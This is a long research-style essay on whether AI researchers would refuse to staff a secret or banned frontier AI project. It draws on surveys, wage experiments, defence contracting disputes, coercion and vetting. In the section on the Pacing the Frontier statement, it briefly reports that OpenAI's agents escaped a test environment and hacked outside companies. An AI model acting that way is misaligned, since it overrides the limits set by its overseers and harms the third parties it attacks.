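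Competition weakened the position of both employees and their employers. In 2026 Google could tell its staff that its rivals had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon could tell Anthropic much the same. The government could also penalize a company in ways it could not penalize employees who signed a petition. Anthropic's experience gave other companies reason to think that refusing "any lawful use" would bring legal and commercial trouble. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade association, warns that the September ruling leaves contractors less certain about what might lead the government to give them the same label.

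If every company able to build a leading model had refused, the Pentagon would have had to accept limits, wait or force a company to comply. But OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. Employees at OpenAI and Google had foreseen this risk, so they had asked their employers not to let the government divide the companies.

### If the work were secret and illegal

These disputes took place in public and concerned work that American law allowed. A covert AI project would deprive objectors of publicity, which was their most effective means of pressure. Google kept Maven from most of its staff for about five months using only a subcontract and discretion. A state could add security clearances, compartmentalisation and the threat of prison. Staff could not gather 4,000 signatures against a project that few of them knew about, and someone who objected might not know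 whether any colleague agreed.

A company pressured in secret would also be in a weaker position than Anthropic, because it could not rally customers or rival companies' staff and might be unable to sue without revealing classified information. The government openly threatened Anthropic over two limits in one contract, and it could make secret threats to a company over something it wanted far more.

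But secrecy would make it harder to replace a company that refused. The Pentagon could approach half a dozen large companies and let them see one another sign. The organisers of a covert project would have to approach each company quietly, and after every refusal, that company's executives and lawyers would know what the government had asked for. The organisers would also have fewer companies to try, since only a few can build a frontier model, while many can label objects in drone video.

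A ban would also remove the excuses that made agreement easy. Google's leaders were able to tell staff that the work was lawful and that competitors were doing it too. A contract for "any lawful use" would not cover a forbidden training run, unless the government secretly declared the run legal. Employees who reported such a run could claim the MIRI draft's whistleblower protection, whereas those who protested against Maven and the 2026 deals were objecting to lawful work.

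The Pentagon was mostly buying technology that the companies had already developed, and a company's refusal does little to stop the use of technology it has already handed over. The military kept using Google's algorithms after Google left Project Maven, and used Claude in a war after the government had blacklisted it. A covert project that began with copies of existing models and code could likewise keep using them whatever their developers later decided, and would need willing people only to improve them.

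## What AI researchers say they would refuse

The disputes at Google involved a few thousand employees, but most AI researchers have never had to risk their job by refusing work they object to. Many have answered surveys about what they think and, less often, what they would do. None of the main surveys asked whether respondents would join a frontier AI project that a law or treaty forbade. The closest evidence is researchers' answers about military work, their views on how dangerous AI is, and the statements they have signed.

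### Answers about military work

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the most detailed survey on refusal, which dates from 2019. The survey went to 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of it.

These researchers had little trust in armed forces. They rated how far they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Those working in the United States gave the American military an average of 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56 in a similar survey. The researchers gave the United Nations 1.74. In the same survey, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, but they did not necessarily fear superintelligence, because the survey's definition of safety was broad enough to include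 making any AI system more robust.

Each respondent then considered two of three kinds of military work: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance for intelligence agencies, and logistics, such as storing and moving supplies. For autonomous weapons, 58% strongly opposed other researchers in their country doing the work, compared with 20% for surveillance and 6% for logistics. Zhang and colleagues asked everyone who opposed an application, strongly or somewhat, what they would do if their own organisation took it on, and let them choose several actions. The percentages below are shares of all respondents who considered the application, including those who did not oppose it.

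| Action | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively avoid working on the project | 54.8% | 29.4% | 10.3% |
| Express concern to a superior | 50.9% | 28.7% | 8.9% |
| Sign a petition | 45.0% | 24.6% | 7.5% |
| Join a public protest | 29.2% | 13.5% | 3.2% |
| Speak out anonymously to the media or online | 24.9% | 13.1% | 3.6% |
| Speak out publicly to the media or online | 25.3% | 14.2% | 3.2% |
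| Resign or threaten to resign | 30.9% | 10.7% | 2.5% |

Nearly three-quarters of respondents opposed work on autonomous weapons, but only 55% said they would avoid doing it, and 31% would resign or threaten to. The survey combined these last two responses, so the share who expected to leave must be lower.

Turning down an offer is easier than leaving a job, so the 55% figure is the better guide to how outsiders might respond to a state's covert AI project. The 31% figure is more relevant to a company that breaks the rules using its existing staff. The quarter who would speak out publicly could be a problem for either kind of project, although these respondents were imagining a decision they were free to discuss.

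### How the task changes the answer

Company employees gave milder answers in a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). The researchers emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies and got 160 responses. Of those who gave a view on Defense Department AI projects in general, 38% felt positive about working on them, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative.

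In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read one of five descriptions of a contract their employer might bid for and said how willing they would be to work on it. When the contract was for predicting extreme weather to help American disaster relief, 86% were willing, and 81% were willing when the same work was for a project with allies. When it was for augmented-reality headsets that would make American soldiers more effective in combat, 42% were willing. Between 19 and 27 people read each description, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between disaster relief and combat is large.

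People who disliked the combat projects mostly said they would avoid them or raise concerns with a superior. Resigning, protesting and speaking out publicly were the least popular choices across the whole survey.

These differences show how much a harmless-sounding cover story could help a recruiter, and many respondents might not have checked it. Only 17% said they always knew who was funding their projects, and most did not usually know. Compartmentalisation would be easier among people who are used to not knowing who pays for their work.

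Aiken and colleagues also asked what would make people more willing to work for the Defense Department. Among those who felt positive about it, 40% chose a growing threat from foreign adversaries, compared with 9% of those who felt negative. Appealing to national danger might therefore do more to motivate people who were already willing than to win over objectors.

### How dangerous researchers think AI is

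Someone who refused to work on a prohibited project would probably do so because they thought the technology was too dangerous, which is a different objection from disliking the military. The best-known surveys on this danger come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers three times since 2016. In October 2023 it got answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

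One version asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Among the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, almost half still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

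Researchers can also agree that a danger deserves attention but doubt that it is as large as people say. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. AI safety researchers mostly disagreed that the risks are overstated, while the other groups leaned slightly towards agreeing.

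In a larger survey, few AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to respond in the summer of 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Asked for their single biggest worry, 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will follow human values and stay under human control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%.

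O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction, which they think treats respondents as forecasters and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. But the two surveys' results are compatible, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. People are more likely to give up a job over their greatest worry than over one concern among many, so the low figures from O'Donovan and colleagues are probably the better guide to how many would have refused in 2024. Researchers may have become more worried since the two surveys.

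The most recent evidence from people at frontier companies comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven of them worked at frontier companies and four used to. Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample is small, and the participants were probably more interested in the subject than most researchers, since the interviewers recruited partly through papers and workshops on self-improving AI.

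The interviewees disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. Some feared that a fixed limit would stop harmless progress, and one frontier company researcher said getting people to verify their compliance would be "a nightmare". Almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency. A ban would therefore apply to some researchers who share its supporters' fears but doubt that a ban is the right answer. Those researchers might be more willing to report a secret project than to refuse ordinary work on frontier AI.

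Field and colleagues also found that staff at frontier companies regularly discussed the danger at work, and that their leaders encouraged these discussions. One PhD student, by contrast, said that people who raised the subject in universities risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Neither setting seems to have a professional norm against the work. Company staff can talk openly about a possible catastrophe and continue their work without colleagues thinking less of them.

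There is little evidence about Chinese researchers, although China would help lead the coalition in MIRI's draft agreement. O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey only in English, and about 8% of the respondents who said where they worked named China. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, and that Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented". If that view is typical, few Chinese researchers would refuse out of fear of superintelligence, though few might be eager to build it either.

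Where researchers trained also affects whom they trust. In the 2019 survey, those with American undergraduate degrees rated their trust in Chinese technology companies at an average of 0.46 out of 3, and in Western ones at 1.29. Those with Chinese degrees rated Chinese companies at 1.16 and Western ones at 1.56. A researcher who would refuse to help a foreign project might therefore have fewer doubts about one at home.

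### What people have signed

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely. More than 800 people had signed at its launch, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The AI Safety Newsletter later counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from both left and right.

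The statement demands a ban but does not commit its signers to refuse work. Most of them could not build superintelligence anyway. The statement may help persuade governments, as the missile-defence pledge was meant to persuade Congress, but a covert project would lose few candidates because of it.

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, has far more relevant signers, because it came from employees of the companies building the most capable models. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On the day it appeared, the statement had 1,134 signatures, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's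 *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By early August it had 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

The signers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and engineers who train new models. A few worked in sales or recruitment, but the signers included many of the people a covert project would most want to hire, unlike the signers of the 2018 autonomous-weapons pledge or the 2025 statement.

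*Pacing the Frontier* does not commit its signers to refuse work, leave a company or stop training a model. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, a request that appears in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder notes that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one later.

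Signing did not set employees against their employers, whereas the petitions at Google had. OpenAI said it hoped to help develop the tools, according to thezvi. Yet 267 of the first 1,134 signers stayed anonymous, even though several executives had given their names. The anonymous signers' reasons are unknown, but if nearly a quarter withheld their names from a request this mild, many fewer people would probably sign a promise to quit. The laboratory scientists who wrote to Congress about missile defence in 1986 did not promise to quit either.

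No pledge by individual researchers not to build superintelligence appears to have attracted a comparable following. Such a pledge could model its promise on the autonomous-weapons pledge and define forbidden work using the limits on computing power in MIRI's draft agreement. It would be easier to sign if it took effect only once a ban was in force, since frontier company employees could then sign without leaving their present jobs.

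### Fear inside the companies

By November 2026 some employees were more alarmed than the July statement suggested. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Readers cannot infer from the number of sources how many employees hold each view.

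Researchers who think a model is too dangerous to release may still be willing to build it. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would mean continuing to develop them. Seventeen of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had expected advanced AI systems for coding or research to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. People who get used to working on powerful systems that the public never sees might find a secret government project less strange.

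A few people have left. Jacob Coxon, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, quit Anthropic in September, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Fortune (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, had resigned in February, warning that "the world is in peril". He did not say exactly why he was leaving, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as writing that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

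These departures are few compared with the number of employees who have expressed concern. Seniority doesn't seem to explain the difference. According to one account in Fortune (2026), "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

### Why stated views are a poor guide to refusal

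People answering a survey do not have to give up a salary, explain themselves to a manager or find another job. Project Maven at Google gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Maven's software analysed drone video, so the closest comparison is with the 2019 survey's answers about surveillance. For every 100 respondents who said they would sign a petition against surveillance work, about 43 said they would resign or threaten to. At Google, nearly 4,000 people signed a petition and about a dozen resigned, or roughly 3 for every 1,000 signers.

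The comparison exaggerates the gap. Some employees may have threatened to leave without doing so, most signers did not work on Maven, and Google gave way before others had to decide. But the survey ratio is more than a hundred times the Google one, and these differences are unlikely to explain all of it. Experiments that offer people real money for objectionable work come closer to an actual choice than a questionnaire does.

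Surveys also miss many of the highly cited researchers whom a covert project's recruiters would especially want. Zhang and colleagues compared their respondents with a sample of people who had not replied, using the h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work. Respondents averaged 14 and the others averaged 20. Respondents were also more likely to be PhD students (33% against 20%).

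The subject of a survey can affect who answers it. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, declined because he thought many of the questions took the "AI-doomer" point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but this does not show whether worried people within each group were more likely to reply. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, about three times the researchers' average. The audience was not made up of AI researchers and the wording differed slightly, but some of the gap probably reflects who chose to come.

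Even an accurate measure of fear would not predict refusal well, because many people who see a high risk also expect large benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% perceived both. Others think building the technology themselves is safer than leaving it to someone else. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines what might happen if AI systems took over AI research. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Both men also signed *Pacing the Frontier* and help run companies that are trying to automate AI research.

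Their position is consistent if they believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing. *Pacing the Frontier* makes this argument, saying that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down by itself. A working ban would remove that reason for continuing. Someone who builds frontier AI today because competitors would otherwise get there first might refuse once inspectors had shown that the competitors had stopped. Survey answers overstate how many people would resign now, but more may be willing to refuse under a ban than their present behaviour suggests.

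That effect would last only as long as researchers trusted the inspectors. A recruiter could try to restore the old argument by claiming that another country was cheating, as Soviet officials did with germ weapons. Nobody appears to have tested how well this would work by asking frontier company staff whether they would join a secret project under a verified ban, then asking again after telling them that a rival had broken it.

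## Pay, patriotism and coercion in the market for AI researchers

Survey respondents who promise to refuse a job usually haven't been told what it pays. Economists have measured how much extra pay people want for work they consider wrong, which gives a rough idea of the wage premium a covert AI project would have to offer. A government could also threaten researchers or appeal to their patriotism, which might make the premium unnecessary.

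### The price of objectionable work

In 1776 Adam Smith explained the "exorbitant rewards" of actors and opera singers partly by the public's low opinion of their work. If opinion improved, he reasoned, more people would apply and pay would fall. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, turn this idea into a simple model. A person accepts a job if

w − c − θm ≥ u

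where w is the wage, c is the effort the job takes, m is how immoral people think the job is, θ is how much this person minds doing immoral work, and u is the value of their next-best option. The model predicts that employers will pay more for work with a high m, and that people with a low θ will take it. The wage only has to satisfy the last person the employer needs. If enough qualified people have a θ near zero, the premium will be small however strongly everyone else objects.

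In the 1990s, the economist Robert Frank asked students at Cornell University to imagine two jobs writing advertisements for $30,000 a year, one for the American Cancer Society and one for Camel cigarettes. Nearly 90% preferred the charity, and on average they wanted about 80% more pay to switch. An employer could pay less than that average by hiring the students who asked for the least.

Frank also studied the actual earnings of recent Cornell graduates. Nyborg (2014), in *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, reports that jobs other people rated as more socially responsible paid substantially less, even after Frank allowed for sex, courses and exam results. A later study of more than 100,000 employees in Norway found the same pattern for men but little or no effect for women.

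Benedict, McClough and McClough (2006), in *The price of morals*, object that new graduates have had little time to weigh salary against conscience. They studied 440 business economists instead, and estimated that those in profit-making firms earned almost 150% more than those in non-profit and government jobs. But the average salaries in the two groups were about $105,000 and $77,000, a difference of only 38%. The larger figure corrects for the kinds of people who choose each sector, so it depends heavily on the method.

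The Swiss figures are smaller. Schneider and colleagues asked people to rate how immoral various industries were and compared the ratings with wages from 2010 to 2016. An industry rated one standard deviation more immoral paid between 7% and 15% more, depending on the raters and the industries rated. Arms makers and tobacco wholesalers may pay well for other reasons too, so the researchers also ran experiments.

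### Wages in two laboratory markets

The first experiment took place in Zurich in 2017, with 240 participants in markets of six workers each. Over 15 rounds, workers named the wage they wanted for advising a real client, who would later choose one of ten options. Nine options earned the client a franc and added a child's malaria treatment to a UNICEF donation. The tenth earned the client nothing and took a treatment away. In 12 markets the job was to recommend a good option, and in the other 28 it was to recommend the bad one while assuring the client that it was the best. Everyone in a market could see who had taken the work, along with that person's photograph.

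Beforehand, participants had played a dice game in which they could lie to gain at someone else's expense. The researchers classed the 66 who did as less concerned with morality than the other 174.

Almost everyone was willing to give honest advice, and the wage for it fell towards 2.90 francs. Dishonest advice paid 2.58 francs more on average, and the gap grew over the rounds. The more scrupulous workers asked for the dishonest job 62% of the time, compared with 91% for the others, and about a fifth of them never asked for it at any wage. Firms filled about 1.2 fewer dishonest jobs than honest ones per round, so refusals reduced the amount of harmful work. However, the workers who refused gave up only a few francs a round, which is weak evidence of how they would respond to an offer of millions.

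In the second experiment, in 2023, refusing could not prevent any harm, because computer-controlled workers would fill all four jobs in each round if the human participants demanded too much pay. The immoral job was to pass on a false statement playing down gun deaths among American children and to move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. Workers could give up 0.20 francs of their pay to move 0.40 francs instead of 0.60.

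Scrupulous participants tended to avoid this job, and were 21.5 percentage points less likely than the others to end up doing it, even though someone who cared only about results should have wanted it, to do it less harmfully. One participant left the room and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would not change the donations. Some AI researchers say they build dangerous systems because someone less careful would otherwise do it. The experiment suggests that many people with scruples would not find that argument persuasive enough to join.

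The immoral job paid 0.95 francs in the last five rounds, 59% more than a version that moved donations towards gun safety. That premium is smaller than in the first experiment, probably because willing workers were easier to find. More than half the participants had lied in the dice game, and each market needed only four units of work, which two of its six participants could supply. A covert project with few posts and many indifferent candidates would have the same advantage.

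### Offers to AI researchers

AI companies already pay larger premiums than these to move people between ordinary jobs. Zhineng Yongxian's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese account of the hiring boom, describes a researcher who tripled their salary to 3 million yuan (about $420,000) by changing employers. A few people at each leading Chinese company reportedly earn 100 million yuan (about $14 million) or more a year. One recruiter thinks only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining, the first stage of building a language model.

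American offers have been higher still, though the largest figure is disputed. In 2025 reports spread that Meta was offering top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (Ning, 2026) collects the accounts. Sam Altman of OpenAI said publicly that Meta was making offers, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that they were real and called them cheap compared with the value a company creates. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the number combined several kinds of pay.

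A state could match most of this. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts yearly packages for elite Chinese specialists at up to $2.8 million. Paying 1,000 researchers that much would cost $2.8 billion a year, while the four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, by Ning's count. Hiding the salaries might be harder than paying them, because an inspector could notice a researcher who left a well-known company and kept living like a millionaire.

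A ban could also make researchers cheaper to hire. Ning argues that companies pay these sums to people whose skills are the current bottleneck, because one failed training run can waste a fortune and a rival would gain from hiring the person who could have prevented it. When a different skill becomes the bottleneck, the premium shifts to that skill. Under a ban, legal employers would stop bidding for people who can train frontier models, and shares in AI companies would probably fall. An offer that looks ordinary in 2026 might then be the best a researcher has.

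Some of the people a project would most want to hire are already rich. Anthropic's share sale in November created hundreds of millionaires, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026). Someone who could retire tomorrow gives up little by refusing a job. Better-paid people may also be more willing to act on their conscience. In the second Zurich experiment, workers were more likely to give up some pay to do the right thing in rounds with higher wages.

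Recruiters find that money sometimes isn't enough to win a candidate. ITHome's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026) describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, courts candidates who have several huge offers and choose partly by mission and colleagues. Cursor bought an unusual stringed instrument for one of them, a trained violinist. Pay may be better at attracting people than at keeping them. By one count that Ning cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

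Ten core researchers had left DeepSeek by the time it published its report on the V4 model. Wan (2026), in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*, quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money is certainly not a problem and that keeping the team together may be the greatest risk. Rivals had lured some of the researchers who left with very large offers, so even a company with a strong sense of mission can lose people to money.

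These candidates were choosing between legal jobs, and few seem to have had moral objections. A rich researcher with no objection might still join a covert project for the large computers, able colleagues and chance to be first that it could offer, especially since no legal employer could offer frontier work under a ban. Similar research opportunities drew many Soviet geneticists into germ weapons work. Wealth therefore makes refusing easier only for people who already want to refuse.

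### Who takes the job when the scrupulous decline

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in August that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared people were joining for the wrong reasons, and that candidates faced a blunt question about money in their interviews. Fore reports that Amodei also wants recruits to tell the companies they rejected why they chose Anthropic, because a rival that hears the same reasons often enough "gets really sick of it". Recruiters for a covert project would rarely hear such explanations, since a researcher who suspected something illegal would be wise to decline politely without giving a reason.

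If scrupulous researchers decline, people less troubled by the risks will do the work. In the second Zurich experiment, scrupulous workers gave up pay to reduce harm or increase a benefit in 40% of cases, and the others did so in 16%. By analogy, a covert AI project would lose the staff most likely to report a worrying test result or ask for a training run to stop. Secrecy would also keep out external reviewers who might notice what the remaining staff had missed.

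In the same experiment, Schneider and colleagues unexpectedly found that people hired for the immoral job chose the more responsible option about 34% of the time, compared with 17% for people hired for the moral one. Higher wages seem to explain part of the difference. Guilt may explain some of the rest, if a small sacrifice made workers feel better about doing a bad job. People who agree to harmful work are not always careless about how they do it. Even so, the immoral job would probably have done less damage if more people with scruples had taken it.

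These experiments are only indirect evidence about AI safety. The dice game measured honesty, and an honest researcher may think that fears of superintelligence are exaggerated. Such a person could join a prohibited project with a clear conscience and run it carefully, but might not look for dangers they did not believe in. No known study has compared the safety practices of AI teams whose members are more worried with those of teams whose members are less worried.

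Selection might also make the team less productive. Nyborg describes a 2011 experiment in which people joined either a group that paid them 50 Norwegian kroner or one that gave the same sum to the Red Cross. They then decided how much of their own money to share with their group. Members of the Red Cross groups shared more and kept doing so, while cooperation in the paid groups soon collapsed. A project that recruited mainly with money might likewise get researchers who kept their best ideas to themselves.

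It might also lose some of the most able candidates. According to Columbia Business School's summary of an experiment by Vanessa Burbano in an online labour market, freelancers who had read about a company's good works asked for 44% less than those who had not, and top performers were the most willing to give up pay. A freelancer on a short contract risks much less than a researcher choosing a career. Nyborg also warns that research on whether responsible employers attract better staff is "in its infancy".

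### Patriotism and defence work

A recruit who believes that a project will protect their country may not see it as immoral. In the model's terms, patriotism lowers m, which reduces the wage premium. Appealing to patriotism therefore costs less than offering higher pay, and it can also attract conscientious people whom money would not.

American AI companies have moved towards defence work since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and that December it agreed to work with the arms company Anduril on anti-drone defences. Meta opened its Llama models to American national-security agencies in November 2024. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, and OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil.

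These decisions are weak evidence of what employees feel, because military contracts also bring in money. Protests at Google in 2026 may likewise have been smaller more because employees feared layoffs than because they felt patriotic. A government that wanted to build a prohibited AI system would also have to persuade staff that the ban itself endangered the country.

The Chinese government encourages private companies to share technology with the armed forces, a policy it calls military-civil fusion. Reuters reported in 2025 that the Chinese military and its suppliers were using DeepSeek's models. Anyone can download those models, so their use does not show that DeepSeek's researchers chose to help. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has spoken more about national ambition than about defence, and told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that China could not remain a follower in AI forever.

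Recent career moves in China suggest that commercial work attracts senior engineers and executives more than national service does. ChinaTechNews reports that more than 100 of them left the large internet companies in a year. Most started specialised companies, joined rival laboratories or took AI into traditional industries. However, such a count would probably miss anyone who left for secret military work.

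Fear of a rival's secret project would probably strengthen the patriotic appeal, mostly among people who were already half willing, as the Georgetown survey suggests. Soviet recruits could not check what their superiors told them about American cheating, but an AI researcher in an open country could ask why the government had not taken its evidence to the inspectors. The recruiter might answer that the evidence was secret, or that the inspectors had already failed. These answers would be most convincing when intelligence about the rival was ambiguous, as it easily could be with hidden chips. But a patriotic researcher who believed the claim could support sanctions, sabotage or tougher inspections instead of helping to build a second secret project.

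### Travel limits and legal powers

Governments can pressure researchers without the torture and detention that Iraq used. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The next month The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, officials stopped two co-founders of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta was buying, from leaving China while the government reviewed the sale.

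Chinese law supports such measures. The government can stop citizens from leaving the country if it decides their departure might endanger national security, and a 2017 law requires citizens and organisations to assist intelligence work. It is unknown whether officials would use that law to make an AI researcher join a project.

Travel limits mainly prevent escape. The best-known insiders from the Soviet germ weapons programme told their stories only after reaching the West, and the MIRI draft's offer of asylum would do little for a whistleblower who could not get to a border. The limits do not force anyone to do good work, and someone without a passport may still be able to resign. They may also put off recruits, since a researcher who expects to lose their passport has a reason to choose less sensitive work.

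The American government has more power over companies than over their employees. Under the Defense Production Act, it can order a company to put government contracts first, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026. But the act's priority power excludes employment contracts, so the government could not use it to stop an engineer from resigning. Congress could bring back conscription, and the agency that would run it has a standby plan for drafting doctors and nurses. Congress could conceivably approve a similar draft of AI researchers, but the vote would be public, so a project that depended on it would not stay secret.

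States can also use the law to keep people out of a project. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from supporting the production of advanced chips in China without a licence. Some people working for Chinese chip companies had to choose between their jobs and their US citizenship or residency. A government enforcing an AI ban could apply a similar rule to prohibited research, which would make even people with no moral objection hesitate.

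Foreign staff have fewer options than citizens. Holders of the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally have up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change their status or leave. An American company that broke a ban could exploit this, because an employee who resigned in protest might also lose the right to stay. Permanent residents can resign more safely. A Chinese researcher could return to China, where pay has risen steeply, but might then struggle to leave again.

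### How vetting shrinks the pool

A secret project would also have to reject people who were willing to join. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, staff on an American Manhattan Project for AI would have to pass background checks and then work under constant monitoring. The checks can take months or years and may include a lie-detector test and interviews with friends and relatives. The article warns that investigators might be unable to clear many of the people the project wanted, because nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China.

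That figure, from the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers worldwide and classifies them by where they took their first degree. Among top-tier researchers working in the United States, MacroPolo put the Chinese share at 38% in 2022, about the same as the American share. American security clearances normally require citizenship, so a project that followed the usual rules would lose much of its talent pool before anyone refused. It could relax the rules for a few exceptional people, as Groves did for Rotblat, but each exception would increase the risk of a leak.

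The conditions would put off others. The policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that if "you tell top engineers they have to go live in rural North Dakota," they will join a start-up instead. A ban would weaken that objection by closing the start-ups that do frontier work. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect AI models, expects the strictest rules to affect only small groups. Most laboratory work does not require direct access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A project could therefore give less sensitive tasks to people it had not fully vetted, if it could keep them from working out what the tasks were for.

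Vetting might remove objectors as well as foreigners. An investigator could easily find a candidate's name on *Pacing the Frontier* or a petition against military work, and might treat the signature as evidence of unreliability. An appeals court accepted a similar argument about Anthropic when it upheld one of the Pentagon's labels against the company. Such screening would protect the project's secrecy but make its staff even less likely to question what they were building.

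China would probably lose fewer people to vetting. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. A covert Chinese project could recruit people with few foreign ties, whose teachers and former employers were all within the government's reach. Those recruits would also have fewer contacts abroad to turn to if they wanted to leave or report the project.

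## How many refusals it would take to stop a secret project

Refusals could stop a covert AI project by leaving it short of staff or by leading someone to report it. A shortage would require almost everyone in the field to refuse, but exposure could become likely once about a quarter of the people approached say no. These results come from simple arithmetic with illustrative inputs, the least certain of which is how often someone who turns down a secret job tells the authorities.

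### The size of the talent pool

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They started with the published credits for six models, which total 2,708 names, and raised the number to account for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little detail for a count.

| Model | Company | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
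| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 |

Three Chinese companies each built a strong model with fewer than 200 credited people, so 200 is a reasonable guess for the full research team a covert project would need. Credits are a loose guide, since some of those named may have helped only briefly.

Scher and colleagues put the overall number of relevant people in the tens of thousands. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI, but Scher and colleagues think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier work. They cite David Luan, who ran an Amazon research laboratory and said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model.

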